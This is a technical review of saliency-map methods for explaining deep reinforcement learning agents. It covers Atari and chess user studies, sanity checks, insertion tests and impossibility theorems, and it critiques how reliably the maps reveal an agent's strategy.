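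Strong Breakout agents dig a tunnel through the brick wall so that the ball bounces around above it and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues found that the far left of the wall suddenly became salient and stayed so for about 70 frames, although they had expected promising tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. They describe the agent as entering a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. However, the region became salient in the map for the critic, which estimates future reward and doesn't choose actions. That estimate should become sensitive to a thinning stretch of wall whether or not the agent is aiming there. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) later tested the tunnel explanation experimentally in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*.

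### Agents that are still learning, and agents that fail

Greydanus and colleagues also saved a copy of each agent every ten million training frames and made saliency maps for all the copies using the same pictures. The early Breakout maps were diffuse. Later, the actor's map concentrated on the ball and paddle, and the critic's on the upper left corner, where the tunnel goes. The maps of half-trained Space Invaders agents were bright around the shield in front of the ship, which the researchers took as a sign that these agents fired upward without aiming.

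In Pong, training shifted the saliency slightly towards the ball. This seems to conflict with the ball's low saliency before the kill shot, but both can be true if saliency varies from moment to moment. A conclusion about strategy can therefore depend on which frames a researcher looks at. The frames also came from games played by fully trained agents. A half-trained agent may rarely reach such positions, so its saliency maps for these frames may not describe how it behaves in its own games.

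The researchers used the maps to debug three other agents that never reached human level. In MsPacman, the maps of several partly trained agents were bright on the corridors but dark on the ghosts and even on the Pac-Man icon. Pac-Man clears the dots from the corridors it visits, so the researchers suspected that the agents located it by how the corridors looked. In Frostbite, where the player leaps between moving platforms, the map was bright at the goal at the top of the screen and dark at the platform the agent was about to jump to. The Enduro agent's map was bright on the distant mountains and dark on the car it needed to avoid.

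The MsPacman maps led Greydanus and colleagues to look at the reward, and they found that the agent received zero, not a penalty, when a ghost caught it. Anyone can check this finding. It may explain why the ghosts were dark in the maps, but testing that would require training a second agent with a penalty.

These diagnoses also depend on knowing the agent's score beforehand. When the ball was dark on a strong Pong agent's saliency map, the researchers inferred that the agent didn't need to look at it, but when the ghosts were dark on a weak MsPacman agent's map, they inferred that the agent was failing to look. Both inferences may be right, but someone who didn't know how well an agent played could not tell from the map which one applied.

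### Value maps, edited networks and an aircraft

In Enduro, the value map of Wang and colleagues' dueling network was bright on the on-screen score and on the road, especially at the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was mostly dark until a car was directly ahead. This fits the definitions of value and advantage. Wang and colleagues used game scores to show that the dueling network learns better, but they offered the maps as illustrations and did not test this interpretation, for example by covering the on-screen score.

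The CoinRun study, *Understanding RL Vision*, did test its attributions. Hilton and colleagues first used them to find which parts of the network detect which objects. They then edited the network's weights by hand to blind the agent to particular hazards, and checked which hazards made the edited agents fail. If a detector labelled "buzzsaw" had actually had a different function, removing it should have caused other kinds of failure.

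Such edits can confirm what a detector does without showing what the agent is pursuing. In the standard CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the far end. When other researchers moved it, agents trained on those levels often ignored the coin and ran to the end anyway. A positive score for the coin in a map of the value estimate is also consistent with this behaviour, because seeing the coin is good evidence that the end is near.

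*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) applies the technique to a very simplified version of a safety-critical task. The agent steers a single aircraft around a circular no-fly zone on a grid of 40 by 40 nautical miles. It can turn the aircraft five degrees left or right or hold its course. The agent has no memory, and its six inputs are the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance to the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. The "map" is a bar chart of the derivative of the highest Q-value with respect to each input.

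In a sample episode, the zone's coordinates had the tallest bars while the aircraft passed the zone (steps 150 to 200), and the distance to the target dominated afterwards. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as the agent prioritizing safety first and then its goal.

A problem with this interpretation is that they describe the zone at one fixed position, (20, 20). If it stayed there throughout training, the network never had a chance to learn what a different position would mean. A neuron in the first layer adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, so a fixed coordinate of 20 with weight $w$ and constant $b$ contributes

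$$20w + b$$

When the zone's position is fixed at 20, a weight $w = 0.5$ with bias $b = 0$ contributes 10, and so does $w = 0$ with $b = 10$. Two networks that differ only in this way would fly identically in every training episode, but their derivatives with respect to the zone's position would differ because those derivatives depend on $w$. The height of the bars is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent is avoiding the zone or has simply learned a curved route. Moving the zone and watching the aircraft would show which, but Mehmeti and colleagues report no such test. They also did not study whether the charts help air traffic controllers.

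### Comparing saliency with human gaze

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared saliency maps with where expert human players look in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. To predict human gaze for any screen, they trained a network on eye-tracking recordings of people playing Atari games. These people played almost frame by frame, which gave them time to look carefully. The researchers then trained 540 agents on six games with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and made saliency maps of the agents with Greydanus and colleagues' blur method.

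The correlation between the two heat maps, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.170 for untrained networks and 0.320 for trained ones. More than half of the final correlation was present before training, because even a network with random weights responds to conspicuous shapes. The gaze predictor is also imperfect, and its correlation with real gaze on new data was 0.562.

The maps became more human-like as the game score rose during training, with an average correlation of 0.81 between similarity and score, though any quantity that changes steadily during training will correlate with the score. Across agents trained with different algorithms, Guo and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.63 over five games. Better agents do seem to have more human-like maps. This makes the maps more plausible to people, but it isn't evidence that they are faithful to the network.

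A more informative experiment varied the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Breakout map was brightest on the ball. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, which makes distant rewards count almost fully, it was brightest on the display of remaining lives. A known change to the agents thus changed the maps in a direction that makes sense. As with any map from the blur formula, however, brightness there doesn't necessarily mean that the number of lives affected the agent's moves.

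Guo and colleagues then tried to diagnose mistakes from 100 frames per game taken just before the agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps resembled human gaze less than usual in these frames, so they attribute the mistakes to bad perception. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps resembled human gaze more than usual, so they blame the policy instead. One Ms. Pac-Man agent ran into a ghost while both the ghost and Pac-Man were bright on its map. Greydanus and colleagues had attributed failure in the same game to ghosts being dark on the map, but this example shows that an agent can still play badly when the right objects are bright.

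The diagnosis would be stronger if training an agent to see better fixed the first kind of mistake but not the second. Guo and colleagues did not test this. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing them by altering the game state.

### A cue planted in the picture

Greydanus and colleagues ran one experiment in which they knew beforehand what the saliency maps should show. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The hint had one position for each possible action, and its brightness pattern encoded the action to which an expert agent gave the highest probability. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices. An agent could do this by looking at the game, but reading the hint was easier. Control agents were trained the same way, but with random values in the hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself.

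The researchers stopped training after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human baselines. They could not tell the overfitted agents from the others by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games. The hint pixels were bright in the overfitted agents' maps.

This experiment is a positive control, a test on a case where the method ought to find something. The control agents' frames also had hint pixels, so a method that simply marked conspicuous parts of the picture would have highlighted them for both kinds of agent. The experiment is good evidence that the blur method can detect a strong cue that an agent relies on, at least when the cue is on the screen when the agent decides.

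The cue was also very easy to find. It stayed in one place, contained the whole answer in every frame and required no memory, and the researchers knew where to look. These conditions don't hold for the kill shot or the tunnel, where the claim is about what the agent does with an object over many frames. Even for the overfitted agents, the map highlighted both the ball and the cue in some frames, and it cannot show how an agent combined the two.

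### Can people spot the flawed agent?

The same agents served in a survey of 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched videos of an overfitted and a control agent playing Breakout and answered questions about them. Then they watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again. One question asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency |
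|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfitted agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18. Their comments suggest that the maps caused the change, since those who switched generally said they had noticed the overfitted agent attending to "the green dots". When asked what that agent mainly used to make its decisions, 67.7% chose the ball after watching the plain video, and the same share chose the hint pixels after seeing the maps.

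But all the students saw the plain videos first, so their second answers also followed a second viewing and a repeat of the question. A separate group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how much this matters. The task also suited the maps unusually well, because one agent had a planted flaw in a fixed place. After seeing the maps, 13 of the 31 students still didn't pick the control agent.

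### Helping people solve a problem

Puri and colleagues showed fifteen chess puzzles to forty club-level players (rated 1600 to 2000). Each puzzle came either without a map or with one of three kinds of map:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Blur formula (Greydanus and colleagues) | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Q-drop (Iyer and colleagues) | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

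On these figures, SARFA helped players, and the two older kinds of map were worse than no map. Puri and colleagues report that the blur maps often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the winning tactic. But they also write that the Q-drop maps were "marginally better than showing no saliency maps", which contradicts their own table, where players with those maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles and took longer. They claim in their introduction that SARFA raises accuracy by nearly 25% and cuts time by 31% compared with existing approaches, but this doesn't follow from the table either. At least some of these numbers must be wrong, and the Q-drop figure is the least reliable.

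The experiment measured whether a map makes a good hint. The maps explained moves chosen by Stockfish, which is far stronger than any of the players. A map that highlights the pieces behind Stockfish's move therefore reveals part of the solution. A chess teacher who circled the same pieces by hand would help just as much without knowing how Stockfish works.

The same applies to Puri and colleagues' automatic comparison. Three chess experts rated above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA matched their markings better than the older methods did, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score measures agreement with strong human players, and it would measure faithfulness only if Stockfish's moves depended on the same pieces the experts marked.

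### Predicting what the agent will do

Predicting what an agent will do is closer to what someone supervising it needs. Iyer and colleagues tested how well forty participants could predict the moves of an agent playing Ms. Pacman. Participants watched a short clip that stopped just before an important move, then saw three still frames. Half saw the frames as ordinary screenshots and half as object saliency maps. They then predicted which way Pacman would turn.

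The saliency group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, a difference well within chance. The maps replaced the screenshots, so the saliency group couldn't see the maze walls or identify the objects. Doing equally well with less of the game visible could mean that the maps supplied something useful. But the Q-drop formula uses the Q-value of the action the agent is about to take, so a map of the decision frame contains some information about the answer, and participants still didn't predict better with it.

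Results varied widely between situations, which the averages don't show. In one clip, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pacman to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the saliency group correctly expected it to continue down towards the pellets. The saliency group did better in two of the ten clips and the screenshot group in one. With ten comparisons, none of these three differences would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple testing, but a separate test found that the effect of the maps varied between clips.

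Participants also judged whether a set of maps belonged to a clip they had just watched. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. People can therefore learn to connect maps with play, but they were still far from reliable after twenty trials.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran a larger experiment with 124 people who had no background in AI. The agent played a small strategy game in which it chose which of four quadrants to attack. One group saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third saw the game with "reward bars", and the fourth saw all three. Reward bars split a Q-value into parts, such as the expected gain in points from destroying enemy forts and the expected loss from damaging friendly ones.

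Participants predicted each of 14 decisions before they saw the explanation for it. This is a stricter test of an explanation than Iyer and colleagues' task, because people had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions to a new one. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved over time. For three decisions, the group that saw everything did worst and the group that saw no explanation did best. One participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some of those who saw everything tried to weigh all the maps and bars and got confused. The group that saw everything also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

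### Describing a strategy and choosing between agents

At the end of the session, Anderson and colleagues asked participants to describe how the agent made its decisions, and scored the descriptions. People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than people who saw neither ($p = 0.005$). The difference between everyone who saw reward bars and everyone who did not was also significant ($p = 0.012$), but the same comparison for saliency maps was not ($p = 0.086$).

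The content of the descriptions supports the same conclusion. Only eight people noticed that the agent overestimated its risk of damaging friendly units, and all eight had seen reward bars. Maps may have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, but the evidence is weak. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, 10 had seen maps, and seven or eight would be expected by chance because about half of all participants saw maps.

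Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, asked whether saliency maps work better when the moments shown are well chosen. They trained three Pacman agents: one with the ordinary reward, one that earned points only for power pills, and one that lost 100 points whenever a ghost ate it. They made short video summaries of each agent from five scenes, chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that looks for varied scenes where the best action has a much higher Q-value than the second best. They recruited 133 participants online and showed half of them the summaries with saliency maps in green.

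Well-chosen scenes helped participants judge the agents. Without saliency maps, participants who saw these scenes picked the better of two agents about 70% of the time, compared with 54% for random scenes ($p = 0.014$). They were also better at naming the objects that mattered to each agent's strategy.

Adding saliency maps produced no significant improvement in any test, though two results came close. With random scenes, the share of correct choices between agents was 54% without maps and 65% with them ($p = 0.062$). With selected scenes, the score for written descriptions of the strategies was 1.50 without maps and 2.13 with them ($p = 0.088$).

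These p-values come from one-sided tests for improvement, so ordinary two-sided tests would roughly double them. One-sided tests can also miss harm. When participants had to name the important objects after watching random scenes, they scored 1.5 on average without maps and 0.73 with them. The reported p-value is 0.965, but a one-sided test for harm would have given about 0.035. This is one of several results and nobody predicted it, so it may be due to chance, but the difference is larger than in either of the encouraging results.

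Participants' comments suggest why the maps had so little effect. They mentioned the green highlighting in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers about strategy, and some found it hard to follow in a moving video. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good if its saliency was spread over the screen, because it seemed to be considering more information, when it had not yet learned what was important. Greydanus and colleagues interpreted their diffuse early maps in the opposite way. The 19 participants who had studied or researched AI did better at choosing between agents when they had maps, but there were only four or five of them per group, so this is only weak evidence that the maps suit developers better than the public.

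Huber, Weitz and colleagues also point out that nobody knows the true reasoning of their agents. They scored participants' answers according to the rewards they had trained the agents on, but an agent rewarded only for power pills may not respond to the picture of a power pill as a person would. A participant who read the saliency map correctly could therefore lose marks.

A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), kept the video summaries but replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition, the technique behind Anderson and colleagues' reward bars. Its stated reasons are that saliency maps had proved lacking in the 2021 study and that the decomposed values are part of the agent's own decision model. But the agent has to learn a separate Q-value for each type of reward, so the technique can't explain an agent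 already trained in the ordinary way.

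## Does a saliency map reflect what the network computes?

Researchers also test saliency maps against the network itself, because people's reactions to a map can't settle whether it is faithful. In one test, they scramble the network's weights and check whether the map changes. In another, they hide the whole frame and check whether revealing the pixels the map ranks highest does the most to restore the network's output. Both tests work without a human judge, but they can't compare the map with a correct answer because nobody has one.

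### Scrambling the network

An edge detector, which has no access to any network, can produce pictures that look much like saliency maps. A viewer could take the outline of a bird as evidence that a classifier recognised the bird by its shape. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore proposed a test of whether a map depends on what the network has learned:

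1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A saliency map that reflects what a network computes should change a great deal when the network's weights are randomized. On image classifiers, plain gradient maps changed this much, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map even when all the weights were random.

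Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised many layers, the bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But when they kept the scores' plus and minus signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. The formula multiplies each pixel's averaged derivative by that pixel's difference from the baseline, so the input image is visible in the map regardless of what the network computes.

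The test can rule out a method but can't establish that one is faithful. A map that displayed a meaningless scramble of the weights would change at every step and pass. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed.

### The same test on Atari agents

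Huber and colleagues applied the test to agents trained with DQN on MsPacman, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. These agents have no memory and receive the last four frames at once. The researchers compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 states from each game: occlusion with a solid patch, Greydanus and colleagues' blur method, SARFA, RISE (which hides random parts of the frame) and LIME (which deletes irregular regions).

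Most of the maps depended on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient maps had in the earlier study. LIME's maps appeared to depend too little on the weights according to one of the three similarity measures, which compares edges. This is probably a harmless effect of LIME dividing a given frame into the same regions whatever the network's weights are, which keeps the borders between regions in place.

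A more serious problem with the blur method was that its maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer, which turns the network's features into action values. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but replacing the blur formula with the occlusion formula, which uses only the Q-value of the chosen action, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. They concluded that the original formula measures a general disturbance across all the outputs.

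A short calculation suggests why. Let $\Delta$ be the change that a blur causes in the last hidden layer, and let $W$ be the output weights for $m$ actions. The Q-values change by $W\Delta$. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected blur score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\|W\Delta\|^2\right] = \tfrac12\, m\,\sigma^2\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

Even with a random output layer, the map is bright wherever blurring changes the hidden layer most, and a trained output layer will often produce bright patches in the same places. The change in the chosen action's Q-value, however, is a single weighted sum of the changes in the hidden layer. It is positive for some patches and negative for others, and replacing the weights with random ones scrambles that pattern.

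The repair therefore made two changes at once, because the occlusion formula omits both the other actions and the squaring. Adebayo and colleagues' result for integrated gradients shows that keeping the signs can matter a lot by itself. Huber and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by squaring the chosen action's change, but they did not try that.

### Uncovering the frame

The insertion test checks whether the pixels with the highest saliency scores affect the output. It starts with a completely hidden frame and uncovers pixels from the highest score to the lowest. Huber and colleagues uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, and ran the network after every step. They plotted the output for the action being explained and measured the area under the curve.

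Suppose the output goes from 0 for the hidden frame to 1 for the full frame, with two measurements in between. A map that ranks the important pixels first might give 0, 0.8, 1, 1, which averages 0.7. A poor map might give 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1, which averages 0.35. The deletion test instead starts with an intact frame and removes the highest-ranked pixels. Huber and colleagues left it out because it is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps.

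The insertion test had four versions. The hidden frame was either black or filled with random values, and the output was either the chosen action's Q-value (as a fraction of its value for the full frame) or its advantage. The Q-value versions mostly test whether a map highlights the parts of the frame that affect how valuable the situation is, while the advantage versions test whether it highlights the parts that affect the choice of action.

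Perturbation methods also have settings, such as patch size or the number of masks. Researchers often adjust these until the maps look reasonable, which favours plausible maps over faithful ones. Huber and colleagues instead tried 4,918 combinations of settings and scored them with the insertion test on ten states. For each method, they kept the best-scoring combination that took no more than about three seconds per map. Since they tuned the methods on the same kind of test they used for the final comparison, the results probably overstate the methods' performance somewhat.

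The results for Pac-Man (the paper's name for MsPacman) are typical. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation over 1,000 states, and higher is better. The LIME row uses one of the paper's three methods for dividing the frame into segments.

| Method | Black frame, Q-value | Black frame, advantage | Random frame, Q-value | Random frame, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 ± 3.2 | 1.23 ± 1.6 | 0.54 ± 1.3 | −0.52 ± 1.2 |
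| Blur | 0.66 ± 0.8 | 0.15 ± 0.3 | 0.75 ± 0.7 | −0.03 ± 0.8 |
| SARFA | 0.83 ± 1.8 | 1.70 ± 0.8 | 0.76 ± 1.2 | −0.74 ± 1.3 |
| RISE | 1.01 ± 1.8 | 0.21 ± 0.4 | 1.10 ± 2.0 | −0.01 ± 1.1 |
| LIME | 2.47 ± 4.4 | 0.67 ± 0.5 | 0.62 ± 1.1 | −0.36 ± 1.1 |
| Random map | 0.53 ± 0.8 | 0.06 ± 0.3 | 0.85 ± 1.5 | −0.22 ± 1.0 |

With a black frame, occlusion did best on the Q-value and SARFA did best on the advantage. The same was true in Frostbite. In Space Invaders, SARFA again did best on the advantage, but LIME was slightly ahead on the Q-value. In Breakout, versions of LIME did best on both.

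With a random frame, several methods did no better than maps made of random numbers. On the advantage in Space Invaders, the random maps scored 0.89 ± 4.2 and the best of the other methods scored 0.87, which is no real difference. RISE came closest to doing well on every version of the test, but it was far behind whichever method suited a particular version.

With 1,000 independent states, the standard error of occlusion's average score of 3.08 would be about 0.1, so its lead over the random map's 0.53 is not due to chance. But the standard deviations are large, so a method's average score is a poor guide to how faithful its map of any one frame is.

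(The 2022 journal version reports the same scores with the correct formula for SARFA's $K$, so the error in the 2021 appendix was probably only in the write-up.)

### Why the mask matters so much

The original test had used black for both occlusion and SARFA. Huber and colleagues repeated it with grey patches for occlusion and blurred circles for SARFA, which nearly reversed the results for Pac-Man. Occlusion's Q-value score fell from 3.08 to 0.32 when the hidden frame was black and rose from 0.54 to 2.98 when it was random. SARFA's advantage score fell from 1.70 to 0.23 with the black frame and rose from −0.74 to 1.12 with the random one.

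The game's background probably explains much of this. A black patch over a black background changes nothing, so the background gets no saliency. That does no harm if the test starts from a black frame, because the background is already in place. If the test starts from random noise, the agent may need the background restored before it can make out the objects, but the test restores it last when the map was made with black patches.

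A deeper problem is that these frames never occur in play. Training shapes a network's response to frames that look like the game, so its response to a black screen, or to a screen with a hole in it, is a by-product that may reveal little about how it handles normal frames. Huber and colleagues' agents sometimes gave a completely hidden frame a higher value than the real one. When the researchers rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1, some curves turned upside down, and the standard deviation of the advantage scores reached 165, compared with at most 1.42 without rescaling.

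*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions. The map must predict the effects of a specified family of changes to the input, and the network must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. Black patches and blurs fail the second condition for an ordinary Atari agent, which is not trained on frames altered like this. Hausknecht and Stone's Flickering Pong agent would meet it for entirely blank frames, which it saw throughout training, but not for partly hidden ones.

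One remedy for classifiers is to remove the high-scoring pixels from all the training images, train a new network on the altered images and measure how much accuracy drops. The network being tested has then been trained on incomplete images. For an agent, this would mean training a new policy, which might learn a different strategy and so reveal little about the old one.

Recurrent agents complicate the test further because their memory still holds earlier frames. If a researcher hides only the current frame, the agent's output may be close to normal before the test has uncovered any pixels. Hiding the whole history avoids this but produces an even stranger input. Huber and colleagues' agents had no memory, so their scores don't show how the five methods would perform on the recurrent agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied.

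### Can the tests be trusted?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues examined tests of this kind on a small image classifier in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). They compared four saliency methods and an edge detector by replacing pixels one after another and tracking the classifier's confidence. Replacing the pixels with the average colour instead of random colours changed which method ranked first.

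The order of removal mattered even more. If a method is good, confidence should fall quickly when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first and slowly when the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first, but the two orders gave opposite rankings of the methods. With the lowest-scoring pixels removed first, the edge detector was among the best, although it ignores the classifier completely. It gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and painting over those areas removes little information.

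Rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured the consistency of the rankings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often consider anything under 0.65 unreliable. They stress that they tested one network on one task, so their results show only that such tests can be unreliable.

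Later work has not produced an accepted standard. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) finds that altering the images often makes poor maps look better than good ones. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that scores depend on how many pixels each step changes and on which output the researcher tracks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several tests and reporting where they disagree.

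Newer tests on agents also disagree. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) ran insertion and deletion tests on agents in six games and driving simulations, tracking the probability of the chosen action. On MsPacman, RISE did much better than SARFA at insertion (45.7% against 15.6%), but SARFA did better at deletion, where lower is better (18.8% against 26.2%). Huber and colleagues had found SARFA far ahead of RISE in their black-frame test of the advantage. The two studies used different agents and measured different outputs, and either difference could have contributed to the contrast.

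Zuo and colleagues also measured how often an agent still chose the same action after they faded out the areas of the frame that the map left unmarked. RISE scored 92.6% on MsPacman and SARFA 42.4%. But RISE's maps were almost uniform, and a map that fully marked every pixel would score 100% while explaining nothing. Zuo and colleagues' own method, VisionMask, scored 98.7%, but they had trained it to produce maps that preserve the agent's action, which is close to what this test measures.

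Saliency methods can do about equally well on the same test and still suggest different explanations, so a high test score doesn't show which explanation is right. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested learned policies that plan delivery routes. Altering the stop with the highest saliency changed the policy's decision about half the time. Three methods, including plain and integrated gradients, were within two percentage points of one another on this measure, yet they highlighted different kinds of features.

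### An impossibility theorem

Some limits don't depend on the details of a test. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties. The first is completeness, as defined for integrated gradients, meaning that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. The second is linearity, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Both integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on the averaging idea behind Shapley-Shubik, have these properties.

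The theorem is about a user who wants to know how a model's output responds when one feature changes within some range around its current value. The user must decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling, using only the scores. Specificity is the chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity the chance of correctly recognising the second, each taken for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method and any rule for interpreting its scores,

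$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and so already reaches this limit.

Two models with one input each show how the proof works. The baseline is 0 and the current input is 2. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current input, but model A's output is rising at 2, while model B's output peaks before 2 and is falling by then. Completeness gives the input a score of 1 in both models, so you can't tell from the score whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output. Linearity extends the construction to models with many inputs.

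The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and its baseline must at least sometimes lie outside the range of interest. Second, the class of possible models must be able to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can.

The theorem proves that misleading models exist, but not that a particular trained network is one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight standard datasets, and found that integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all their experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were also near chance on images. The image experiments concerned changes to single pixels, whereas a person looking at a saliency map usually wants to know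 about a whole object.

The theorem doesn't cover any of the five methods in Huber and colleagues' benchmark, because none of them is complete, but they may still be unreliable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels of a ball are. It also proves a positive result for scores given to groups of features, which supports scoring the ball as one object.

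Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. In one example, a user wants to know whether changing any of ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect over 90% of the time without false alarms. RISE took about five seconds to run Huber and colleagues' agents on 3,000 masked frames, so 20,000 runs would take roughly half a minute.

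### Maps for a stated question

Huber and colleagues draw a similar conclusion in defence of saliency maps. Each of their five methods can be used to answer a narrow question, though none can show in general which part of the screen mattered most to a decision. In Pac-Man, covering an object with a black patch is much like deleting it, so SARFA with black patches can show which objects' presence mattered to the choice of action, and occlusion with black patches can show which objects mattered to the agent's estimate of the situation. Researchers should therefore choose the question first, then tune a method to it.

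A measure by Yeh and colleagues, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) restates, makes the role of the question explicit. It treats a map $\phi$ as a prediction of how much the output $s$ will fall when an alteration $I$ is subtracted from the input $x$:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\left[\Big(\phi^\top I - \big[s(x) - s(x - I)\big]\Big)^2\right]$$

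Here $\mu$ is the distribution of alterations, which the researcher has to choose. The earlier function rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at an input of 2 is zero. A gradient of zero predicts that the output won't change. If the input is reduced by 0.5, this is correct and the squared error is 0. If it is reduced by 2, the output falls by 1 and the squared error is 1. The same map is therefore faithful for small changes but not for removing the input.

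*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests explanations of agents in Crafter, an open-world game, without masking frames. A language model uses a text explanation of a policy to predict what the policy will do in an unseen state, and the faithfulness score is the share of correct predictions. This test is closer to what a supervisor needs than masking is, though the score also depends on how well the language model reads and reasons.

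The best support for saliency maps comes from Beylier and colleagues, who added up the saliency on each object in Breakout for agents trained with four algorithms, then tested the differences in play. The bricks ended up with about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN and a closely related algorithm, but about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN agents and their close relatives failed almost completely at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks.

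Because all the agents were mapped on the same frames, the size and brightness of the bricks can't explain the difference between the agents. The scores in the altered game confirmed the maps' predictions of which agents would be vulnerable. However, the result is about averages over many frames and agents, and it doesn't show what the DQN agents were using the bricks for.

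## Can a saliency map show why an agent acts as it does?

A saliency map can correctly show which pixels affect a network's output and still mislead a viewer about the agent's strategy. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in Pong. The agents' saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggests a sensible strategy. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible and changed nothing else, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, and their heights have a correlation above 0.99, so an agent can position its own paddle by watching the opponent's.

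Removing the opponent also makes the screen unfamiliar, which could hurt an agent for other reasons. In a second variant, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing the opponent's behaviour also lowered performance.

The opponent's paddle was bright on the maps, which correctly indicated that it mattered to the agents. The mistake was to assume that an agent uses each bright object for the same purpose as a person would.

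### From a bright region to a strategy

*Exploratory Not Explanatory*, by Atrey, Clary and Jensen, describes how people use saliency maps to explain an agent's behaviour. The game's internal state produces a picture, the network turns the picture into action scores, and the chosen actions make up the agent's behaviour over many frames. A saliency map covers only the step from the picture to the scores. The viewer has to infer which object the bright pixels belong to, what the network has learned about it, and how this leads to the behaviour, and several answers can fit the same map.

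Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims of this kind in 11 of them. All 46 equated the bright regions with what the agent was focusing on, and 40 (87%) also included an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only 3 of the 46 (7%) came with further experimental evidence.

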